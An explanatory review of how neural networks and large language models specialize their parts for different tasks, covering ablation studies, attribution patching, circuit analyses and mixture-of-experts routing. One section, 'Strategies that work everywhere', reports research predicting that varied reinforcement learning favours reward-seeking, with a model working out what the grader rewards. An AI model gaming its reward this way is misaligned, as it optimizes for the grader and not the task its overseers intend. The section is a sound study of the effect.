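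The researchers then tried to build one ability out of others. Since a(a + b) = a² + ab, there are two ways to compute it from the simpler rules:

1. Use the addition sub-network to get a + b, then give that result and a to the multiplication sub-network.
2. Use the squaring and multiplication sub-networks to get a² and ab, then give both results to the addition sub-network.

Neither route required retraining. With moderate or strong penalties, both matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). Recombination also worked in networks trained without a penalty, so sparsity wasn't necessary for reuse, though it made the reusable sub-networks much smaller.

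The researchers did the routing themselves by converting each intermediate result into binary digits and feeding it back in through the ordinary input units. The parts therefore exchanged results in the only format that every part had learned to process, which removed the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues had blamed for the lack of reuse. The experiment is good evidence that the parts still work after extraction, but it doesn't show that the network combined them in this way when it computed a(a + b) by itself.

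### The case for sharing

Sharing can help or hinder tasks, and one of Shi and colleagues' experiments shows both effects. They made one rule count five times as much as the others during training. Emphasizing ab or a(a + b) improved average accuracy on all five rules. Emphasizing a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule but reduced it on the rest, while emphasizing a + b reduced accuracy on every rule. One possible reason that emphasizing products helped more than emphasizing squares is that squaring is a special case of multiplication. A network that learns to multiply any two numbers has learned most of what it needs for squares, but one that concentrates on squares may learn shortcuts that fail for other products.

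The networks that improved on every rule were also more specialized than those in which one rule gained at the expense of others. In the more specialized networks, a sub-network's accuracy relative to the full network was about 16 to 19 percentage points higher on its own rule than on the others. Specialization and mutual benefit can therefore occur together, perhaps because early layers were shared and later ones were not.

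The networks trained on 20 tasks reused parts in a more flexible way. They had learned to respond towards a stimulus, to do so after a delay, and to respond in the opposite direction. The neuroscientists could make them perform a delayed response in the opposite direction without the instruction for that task, by combining the instructions for others:

opposite + (delayed − immediate)

Networks that had first learned related tasks learned a new one much faster than those that had first learned unrelated tasks. They could learn it even when training changed only the weights from the instruction inputs. If each task had kept its own neurons, the network would have had nothing to reuse for the new task. However, the method failed for tasks that required the network to judge whether two stimuli matched.

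*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, the paper on Laura Driscoll's experiments mentioned earlier, traces such reuse to patterns of activity over time. One cluster turned a remembered direction into a response. Removing it harmed only tasks with a delayed response, and disrupted the network's activity when the response was due but not while the stimulus was present. Removing another cluster, which mattered for responding in the opposite direction, barely changed activity during ordinary responses. Each cluster is specialized for a step and shared among all the tasks that include that step.

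A network can still use separate patterns of activity for tasks with different demands. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, researchers trained 20 networks on five tasks that involved choosing between options. Four tasks used largely the same directions of activity, although the one with three options needed an extra dimension. The fifth presented its options one after another, so the network had to remember them, and it used directions nearly at right angles to the others.

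Sharing can also help a network generalize. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that learning several tasks leads networks to represent the underlying variables in a form useful for other tasks. These networks could then learn new tasks from few examples. "Abstract" describes how activity is organized across neurons, so individual neurons may still respond to several variables, as in the rotated layer described earlier.

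Training favours separate neurons most strongly when tasks conflict, when they must run at the same time with too little room to keep their codes apart, or when activity is penalized and extreme values occur together. It favours them least when tasks need the same steps. Most pairs of complex tasks share some steps and have others that favour separation, which favours separate parts for a few steps over a separate part for every task.

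### Strategies that work everywhere

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and highly rewarded outputs become more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes mathematically why some traits of a model become more common during this training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Instead of learning a different trick for each environment, a model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide that.

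General strategies can beat local tricks for much the same reason that shared neurons can beat separate ones. Every environment can reinforce a general strategy, but a local trick improves only when its own environment comes up. If training covers 100 environments equally often, each local trick gets about one hundredth of the training. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy model to show that the less likely a model is to seek reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before reward-seeking wins. The boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. General strategies aren't necessarily undesirable. A comment on the post notes that arithmetic also works in many environments.

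These predictions concern how often a model behaves in a certain way, not which neurons produce the behaviour. A model that seeks reward in 100 environments might use the same part of the network in all of them, or it might have learned the same strategy separately in several parts of the network, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did with addition. A general strategy might also be spread through units that do many other things. Varied training could therefore make a model use a strategy more often without making it share more neurons across environments.

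Researchers could look for traits in a model's activations as well as its outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks both in small language models using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success. But a trait can spread without being useful. In a simple simulation in the paper, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that tended to accompany high quality also became more common. Similarly, a pattern of activations could grow stronger during training only because it accompanies whatever earns the reward.

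Ablation would be a more direct test. Researchers could find the units that a model uses to seek reward in one environment, remove them, and check whether the behaviour also disappears in other environments. If it did, and the model could still do arithmetic and write programs, the strategy would have its own units, shared across environments. If the behaviour disappeared only in the first environment, the model would have learned the strategy more than once.

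## Specialized neurons in large language models

Researchers have run ablation tests of this kind on large language models for abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and judging how people feel. In the broadest experiment, Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for four kinds of task and concluded that language models develop the same modular organization as the human brain. Other researchers have found much less separation, partly because they examined different parts of the model and measured separation differently.

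### Attribution patching

Each model that Han and colleagues studied has more than a million feed-forward neurons, too many to ablate one at a time. They therefore used attribution patching, the approximation mentioned earlier, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once. It requires pairs of prompts that are almost the same but have different correct answers, for example:

- original: "The keys on the table" (next word: "are")
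- alternative: "The key on the table" (next word: "is")

The model processes both prompts, and each neuron gets a score:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

The slope measures how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would grow if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original "keys" sentence and 1 on the alternative "key" sentence, with a slope of 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so raising its activation from 1 to 3 while the model reads the "key" sentence should shift the preference towards "are" by about 0.4. A neuron that detects plurals but has no effect on the verb has a slope of zero, so it scores zero.

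Attribution patching also gives a score of zero to a neuron that is equally active on both prompts, even if the model could not do the task without it. Both prompts require the neurons that process ordinary English, for example, so the method tends to miss them. It finds neurons that help the model choose between two answers. These are more likely to differ from task to task than neurons that do general processing, so the method probably makes tasks seem to share fewer neurons than they do.

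### The experiment

Neuroscientists have identified brain networks for each of the four domains that Han and colleagues studied:

- language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject;
- formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and simple operations like sorting numbers;
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as predicting whether an object will float;
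- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each task, the researchers kept only the prompt pairs on which a model got both answers right. They added up each neuron's scores across the pairs and selected the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set.

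Attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, so the researchers also ablated the neurons. They ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of the top neurons for a different task with the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the prompt. For example, while the model computed 86 + 15, they could give the neurons for subject-verb agreement their activations for 86 + 16. If those neurons mattered for addition, the model should become more likely to answer 102 instead of 101.

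On average, the overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for tasks in other domains. The table gives the figures for each domain, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains |
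|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All six models showed the same pattern. The researchers then had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. Its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. The program had to produce four groups, so this doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four.

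One free-form question illustrates a double dissociation. The researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they silenced language neurons, the answer had grammatical errors but the physics was right. After they silenced neurons for physical reasoning, the answer was grammatical but the physics was wrong. These effects required silencing 5% of the neurons rather than 0.1%.

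### How separate the neurons are

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. If each task has 100 top neurons and they share 23, the two sets contain 177 different neurons, and 23/177 is about 13%. A domain therefore looks more like a family of partly overlapping sets of neurons than a single part that all its tasks use.

Tasks in different domains share about 6% of their top neurons (an overlap of 3.0%). Two random sets of this size would share only 0.1% (an overlap of about 0.05%), so the observed overlap is about 60 times what chance would produce. Some of the excess arises because most of the top neurons are in the middle and later layers, but even if they were all in half of the layers, the chance overlap would rise only to about 0.1%. Some neurons evidently contribute to several domains.

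Overlap figures mean little without such a baseline. *SelectInfer* (2026) reports an overlap of 24% to 26% between tasks, which is about what chance would produce, although it is much higher than the overlap Han and colleagues found. *SelectInfer* selected the 40% of neurons that were most active on each task, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 25% on Han and colleagues' measure. The cut-off also affected Han and colleagues' own results. Overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as between them when they selected the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high when they selected the top 5%. Specialization is thus concentrated in the few neurons with the strongest effects.

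The average accuracy loss of 25.9 points also depends heavily on the formal reasoning domain, which had 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average loss to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between losses inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

The ablation method matters even more. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also replaced activations with their average value or with zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the resulting losses on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points.

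| Domain | Alternative activation | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Both of the gentler methods caused losses of less than one point on other domains, so the damage was still selective, but it was also small. The models kept most of their ability in the affected domain, whereas a person with damage to the brain's language areas can lose most of their language and still reason well. Ablating more neurons did more damage but was less selective. Ablating the top 5% of neurons using activations from the alternative prompts lowered accuracy by 43 points within domains and about 17 points in other domains.

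Under the definition used here, the neurons for language and formal reasoning are reasonable candidates for modules, because they are specialized and ablating them does selective damage. The evidence is weaker for physical reasoning and weakest for social reasoning. The term "modular architecture" suggests a stronger claim, that the whole model consists of such parts. Han and colleagues did not test that claim, because they examined small sets of neurons selected for their effect on particular tasks.

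### Prompts, answers and knowledge

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons might overlap because the prompts share a topic rather than because the model solves the tasks in similar ways. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers first repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. The language tasks still formed a group, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly. This suggests that the prompts alone do not create the groups. But the score depends on what makes a model change its answer, and GPT-2 often gives the same answer to both versions of a prompt, in which case the score is mostly noise. GPT-2 also has so few neurons that the top 0.1% is only about 37. For both reasons, it might have failed to show separate groups even if the overlap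 in larger models came from the subject matter.

The more convincing control compared the neuron overlaps with four measures of how similar the prompts were. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity matched the four domains with a score of at most 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This effect was smallest, though still significant, when the researchers measured prompt similarity with SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Subject matter probably explains some but not all of the overlap.

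The format of the prompts and answers could also matter, because Han and colleagues measured attribution only at the last token before the answer. Many formal tasks end with a number, so neurons that help produce numbers might look like neurons for formal reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, since arithmetic problems written in words used many of the same neurons as problems written in digits. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The template might partly explain why physical reasoning shared more neurons with other domains than language or formal reasoning did.

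The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Half of the language tasks test agreement in number, as in "those boys" or "the actresses stand", and eight of the formal tasks are variations on two- and three-number arithmetic. Near-duplicates like these raise the average overlap within a domain, so a wider range of tasks might lower it.

Neuroscience doesn't provide a settled list of domains either. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code because the brain's multiple-demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task, seems to support all three. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites newer evidence that people have a network for abstract formal reasoning, separate from the multiple-demand and language networks. If so, a language model that groups logic with arithmetic and code would resemble the human brain less than it first appeared to. Han and colleagues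 acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested against brain activity.

Even a real difference between domains might be a difference in knowledge, as the library model would predict. Judging that charcoal absorbs light or that an iron chain sinks mainly requires knowledge of charcoal and iron, and inferring that someone who goes to the gym every day wants to exercise requires little more than knowledge of what gyms are for. Three-digit arithmetic is better evidence of a procedure, since a model is unlikely to have memorized every sum. The experiment therefore gives more reason to believe in specialized procedures for formal reasoning than for physical or social reasoning.

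### Comparing sentences with nonsense

Neuroscientists usually locate a brain network by comparing two conditions that differ in one respect. To find the language network, they record brain activity as people read sentences and lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to 18 language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words.

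The researchers then ablated these units in ten of the models. Before ablation, the models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterward, one repeated the word "fool" and another produced fragments like "of An O of". Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm. Ablating even the top 0.125% clearly reduced scores on tests of grammar and language understanding. The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the brain's language network does.

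When the researchers used comparisons designed to find the multiple-demand network, they found units specialized for reasoning in only three of the ten models. For the network people use to think about other minds, they found specialized units in four. The reasoning result seems to conflict with Han and colleagues, who found separate neurons for formal reasoning in all six of their models.

One likely reason is that the two teams examined different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined individual positions in each layer's output, the list of numbers passed to the next layer. A reasoning ability could be well separated in that output and still not show up in individual positions, as in the rotated layer described earlier. Han and colleagues examined feed-forward neurons, whose activation functions make individual units more likely to be meaningful.

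The teams also selected units differently. Comparing two conditions finds units that respond to the difference, whether or not they affect the answer, while attribution patching finds only units that do both. This may matter less for language, because sentences and made-up words differ in almost everything that makes text meaningful. But the hard and easy problems that neuroscientists compare to find the multiple-demand network can differ in incidental ways, such as the length of the numbers. Most of AlKhamissi and colleagues' models were also smaller, and some were older models that reason poorly.

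### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) examined a broader division, between formal and functional linguistic abilities. Formal abilities involve getting the form of language right, including grammar and word endings. Functional abilities are those that people need to do things with language, such as reasoning, knowing facts and understanding other people. If models resemble brains, formal tasks should share one set of mechanisms and functional tasks should use others.

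The researchers took five tasks of each type and found the circuits that five models used for them. To test a circuit, they ran it on the normal prompt while giving the rest of the model activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. If the model still behaved normally, the circuit contained everything the model needed for the task. The circuits generally contained no more than 5% of the model.

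Circuits for formal tasks had little in common with circuits for functional tasks or with each other, so the researchers found no single language network of the kind neuroscientists describe in people. But when they tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another, formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks.

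These two results are compatible. Two circuits might share only a few connections that account for most of their performance, while each also has many connections that matter for only one task. The overlap would then be small, but each circuit could still perform much of the other's task. The circuits might also contain different parts that perform similar operations.

The results of Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues differ less than their conclusions do. Hanna and colleagues looked for a unified network and found too little overlap within a domain to count as one. Han and colleagues also found little overlap within domains, but emphasized that it was about four times the overlap between domains. Hanna and colleagues also combined all functional abilities into one category, so they could not detect separate neurons for physical and social reasoning.

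### Neurons, attention heads and whole blocks

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether two tasks use separate parts of a model, depending on the size of the parts they compare. For example, two tasks might each use 100 neurons in the same feed-forward block, which is the full set of feed-forward neurons in a layer, without sharing any of those neurons. A researcher comparing neurons would conclude that the tasks use separate parts, while one comparing blocks would conclude that they use the same part.

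Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both levels, neurons and larger components, in five models on six tasks, including addition, simple logic and science questions. The larger components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. At this level, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. At the level of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, which supports Han and colleagues.

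Neurons were less consistent across examples than coarser parts of the model. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores, then looked for parts that appeared in at least half of a task's examples. These recurring parts typically made up 89% of the circuit for a single example at the coarser level, but only 4% at the neuron level. Most of the neurons that help a model answer one addition problem may therefore not be important for the next one.

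Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores across all of a task's examples, so their main results could not have shown this variation. Their ablations show that the resulting set of neurons matters across a domain, but not that the model uses the whole set each time it does a task.

Changing the scoring method could also alter a circuit more than changing the task. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the same kind of effect. At the coarser level, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. The contrast between neurons and coarser parts appeared with both methods, so it is a safer conclusion than any particular list of parts.

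Han and colleagues left out attention heads, which may do more general work than feed-forward neurons. *RACE* (2026) selected the most important 1% of units for each of three domains. About 8.5% of the selected feed-forward neurons were common to all three domains, compared with 26% of the selected units in the attention outputs. A model can use the same attention operation to find the subject of a sentence or the value of a variable. Studying only feed-forward neurons probably makes the whole model look more specialized than it is.

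In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One head sent most of its attention to the start of the text, while the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani suggest that sharing parts across tasks may help models generalize, in which case finding the same parts in every circuit would not indicate a flaw in the method.

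Some individual neurons may be general too. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks. If these neurons are equally active on both prompts in a pair, attribution patching would give them a score of zero.

### Groups found without choosing domains

The experiments described so far began with a list of abilities and looked for the parts behind them. Another approach is to group a model's parts first and then check whether the groups match known abilities. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) does this with versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a related model. The paper uses "module" to mean a built-in component of the transformer, which differs from the sense used here.

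Researchers linked skills to model components by working out which skills each of a set of multiple-choice tests required, then pruning the models to find which components mattered for each test. The components formed groups with distinct mixtures of skills, but skills that psychologists would classify together, such as those involving memory or social understanding, were not grouped together.

Bhandari and colleagues then trained only the components linked to the skills that a set of questions required. This changed the weights more than training the same number of randomly chosen components, but did not clearly improve accuracy over it. Training all the components gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that skills in language models are distributed and depend on interactions across the network.

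Their evidence against specialized neurons is weak, however. A component can contain thousands of neurons, so it could serve many skills even if each neuron served only one, as Li and Subramani's results illustrate. Using whole tests to link skills to components is also imprecise, because a single test can require several skills. The training result is more useful for improving one ability by changing only part of a model. Finding the components linked to a skill did not reveal a better part of the model to train for that skill.

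Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, instead divided all of a model's individual neurons into groups while sorting texts by topic, so that each group was matched to the topics on which its neurons were active. In a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the groups for programming, mathematics and science were close together. This resembles the formal domain that Han and colleagues found, although the method was different and nobody had specified the domain in advance.

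The researchers have to choose the number of groups. When Yu and colleagues chose 10, one large group covered programming with algorithms. When they chose 20, that group split into several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. The specialization thus seems to be hierarchical, so a model may have no single correct number of modules. The method also groups neurons by when they are active, which is weaker evidence about their function than ablation.

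Groups of units that are active together need not be separate in their connections. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, linked features (patterns in a layer's activity) that tended to occur together in text, and found distinct communities in two small Gemma 3 models. This is consistent with the earlier prediction that ordinary training produces little structural modularity, because the links represent shared activity, not weights. Features for related topics would form communities whenever those topics appear in the same texts.

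### A shared stage in the middle layers

A model could also divide its work by stage, with the same layers preparing information for every kind of task. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for parts that combine information. They measured synergy, the information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. For example, you can't tell whether two binary digits are the same by knowing only one of them, but you can by knowing both. Redundancy is the opposite, with each source providing the same information.

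According to the summary of the results in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern, so it comes from training. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes a parallel with the human brain, where synergy is concentrated in regions that support higher cognition.

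Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied a similar measure to pairs of attention heads while models solved school mathematics problems. The heads that combined the most information were again mainly in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing the heads that mostly preserved information reduced it the least.

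The middle layers also represented rules in a more abstract form. The researchers gave a model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. They trained a classifier to recognize patterns in sequences from one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The classifier did best when it used what the middle layers had added to the model's representation. In roughly the same layers, the words the model had seen became harder to identify.

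This is good evidence that the middle layers help turn words into more general relations. But Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied only mathematical and symbolic tasks, which fall within just one of Han and colleagues' domains. To show that all domains share a core, they would also have to find that removing the same heads does similar damage to grammar, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

Even then, the result would be consistent with specialized neurons. Han and colleagues found some language neurons in the early layers, but neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers. Attention heads there could combine information for every domain while separate feed-forward neurons process each domain's information. The model would then look unified or divided depending on whether one examined its heads or its neurons.

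### Interference as an explanation

Han and colleagues found specialized neurons in language models, even though training does not penalize the models for activity. They conclude that specialization doesn't require the pressure to save energy that brains face. Their results support this, at least for the specialized neurons they found.

They suggest instead that neurons specialize because of interference between tasks. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel can require narrowing down the suspects, understanding their motives and working out whether a bullet could have come through a window, all while parsing the sentence. Using separate neurons for these tasks would reduce interference in both processing and learning.

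The results for language fit this explanation. A model has to process language alongside every other kind of information, so interference should separate language neurons the most, and they did overlap least with the neurons of other domains. But the overlap could also be low because some language neurons are in early layers that the other domains hardly use. Han and colleagues did not measure or vary interference, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

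They also argue that specialization may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because it appears in both brains and language models. Biologists reason similarly when a trait such as echolocation evolves separately in bats and whales. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often write about mathematics, physical objects and relationships in different places and in different words. The models could have picked up these divisions from the text, so brains and language models are less independent cases than bats and whales.

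The timing of specialization may help explain it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, found that the grouping of neurons by function became stable early in training, before the functions of individual neurons did. This suggests that a model first separates broad kinds of processing and then refines the details, but it doesn't show whether interference or the organization of the text causes the separation.

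Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training two models on the same amount of text about physical and social reasoning. The first model would be trained on documents that each cover one subject, and the second on documents that require both at once. If interference during processing causes the separation, the second model should develop more distinct neurons. If the separation mainly reflects divisions in the text, the first model should.

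## Networks built from experts

Unlike a standard transformer, many of the largest language models have their neurons divided into groups before training starts. In a mixture of experts, engineers replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation. Cohere's Command A+ model, for example, uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for any one token. The design also suggests that experts could serve as modules for different subjects, such as mathematics or law. Whether they do depends heavily on how engineers train them.

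### How the layer works

For each token, a mixture-of-experts layer goes through four steps:

1. The router, a small set of weights, reads the token's list of numbers and gives each expert a score.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, with each probability proportional to e^score.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its expert's probability.

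With four experts, for example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token.

Only the chosen experts learn from a token. An expert that starts out slightly better therefore gets more tokens, improves faster and gets more tokens still, until a few experts do nearly all the work. Uneven use also slows training, because the experts often sit on different chips. To prevent this, engineers usually add a second loss to the prediction loss:

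balancing loss = n × sum over experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × its average probability)

Here n is the number of experts. The loss is high when a few experts get most of the tokens.

### How balancing can prevent specialization

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token, and half of the training text is code and half is prose. The router splits code equally between experts 1 and 2 and prose equally between experts 3 and 4, giving each token's chosen expert a probability near 1. Over all the text, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so the balancing loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, the value for a perfectly even load. But over a batch that contains only code, two experts get half the tokens each, and the loss is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2. When calculated on such batches, the loss penalizes the router for dividing the work by subject, although the overall load is even.

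In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most open-source training software calculated the loss in this second way. The software divided each batch among many chips and calculated the loss separately for each chip's share, which contained only a few texts, often from a single domain. When the researchers instead counted how often the router used each expert across the whole batch, some experts began to specialize in domains such as code and mathematics. The models also improved. In one with 15 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48% to 54%.

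The improvement came from the variety of the text rather than the amount. Calculating the loss on a random sample from the whole batch worked almost as well, even when the sample was no larger than one chip's share. A model that switched to whole-batch balancing a tenth of the way through training gained only about half of the improvement in prediction, perhaps because routing patterns settle early.

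Developers can also balance the load without a loss, by adjusting a number added to each expert's score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes more specialization in a model trained this way than in one whose loss required balance within each text. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) concludes that we should expect current training methods to produce specialized experts. These comparisons show which experts the model uses for each domain, but not whether removing those experts would harm performance only in that domain.

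### What ordinary experts respond to

Many experts specialize in features of individual tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes the experts in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer. In one layer, one expert responds to contracted negative verbs such as "didn't", another to the symbols that end statements in code, and another to punctuation that joins clauses. Others respond to terms from medical research or mechanical engineering, so some experts specialize by subject, at least in vocabulary.

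The prediction loss doesn't require routing to follow subjects. The router receives only the list of numbers representing a token, and two uses of "the" in texts on different subjects may have more similar lists than "the" and "enzyme" in the same medical paper. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that nobody should expect routing to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

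Some experts are also used heavily whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied three models on exam questions from nine domains, including mathematics, law and biology. For each pair of domains, they compared the experts that the router weighted most heavily. The overlap averaged 87%, so in a model that uses eight experts per token, two domains typically shared about seven of their top eight. In each layer, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received a large share of the total weight, up to 70.5%. The committees handled words such as "the", "what" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many different experts depending on the context.

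The overlap may be lower in other kinds of text. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end the same way. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, examined one of the same models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found an overlap of only 19% between the experts for languages and those for other tasks. Languages differ from tasks like mathematics more than sets of English exam questions differ from each other.

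### Testing experts by removing them

Salomone and colleagues also ran an ablation test on Command A+, which has 128 experts per layer. For each of three languages and three skills, they picked the 16 experts that the model favoured most for that kind of text. Before removing any experts, they set two conditions for calling a group a module. Removing the group had to harm its own language or skill more than removing 16 random experts did, and harm any other language or skill of the same type at most a third as much as its own.

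Only the experts for Arabic met both conditions once the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. Removing them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.2 to 49 on Arabic and affected other languages much less. The experts for Spanish, Chinese, mathematics and code all mattered for their own kind of text but failed the second condition. Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why Arabic is special. They suggest that its distinct script and vocabulary make it easy to separate, but this can't be the full explanation because Chinese also has its own script.

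The result for mathematics depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics experts seemed to do fairly selective damage when the researchers measured how probable the model considered correct solutions. But it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions. These accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions. Still, an expert that is specialized by one measure can contribute to general reasoning by another.

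The two teams' results also conflict on how important the widely shared experts are. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing the committee from a single layer cut accuracy on exam questions from 39% to 12% or less, depending on the layer. In Command A+, removing up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered accuracy on a harder version of the exam by only about 11 points. The models differ, and Wang, Xu and colleagues did not compare their committees with other experts that the model used equally often. Frequent use is therefore weak evidence that an expert is important.

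### EMO: one pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the training rule so that groups of experts would form around subjects. They assumed that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, and so required them to share a limited pool of experts. For each document, training works as follows:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the document's tokens.
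2. Put the d experts with the highest averages in the document's pool.
3. Set the other experts' probabilities to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Let each token use its top k experts from the pool.

A network with 128 experts might restrict each document to a pool of 32, from which the router picks eight for each token. The pool can differ between documents, and nobody labels the documents by subject, such as mathematics or law. Documents that the router scores similarly get similar pools, so they train the same experts.

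The smaller the pool, the stronger the constraint. If the pool size d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if d includes every expert, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts. A model trained with a fixed pool size worked worse with other sizes, so the researchers chose d at random for each document. They also had to balance the load over the whole batch, because balancing it over a few documents would have spread each document across many experts instead of keeping it within its pool.

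The researchers compared EMO with a standard model of the same design. Both had 14 billion parameters, used one billion per token and trained on the same trillion tokens. With all its experts available, EMO scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests. They say EMO matches the standard model, which is roughly right, but the new rule may slightly lower performance.

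The models differed much more when the researchers kept only the experts that each subject used most. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. The 15-point loss left the standard model at about 27% on MMLU, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did not prevent the standard model's losses, whereas a single sample prompt with a few worked examples was enough to find a good subset for EMO.

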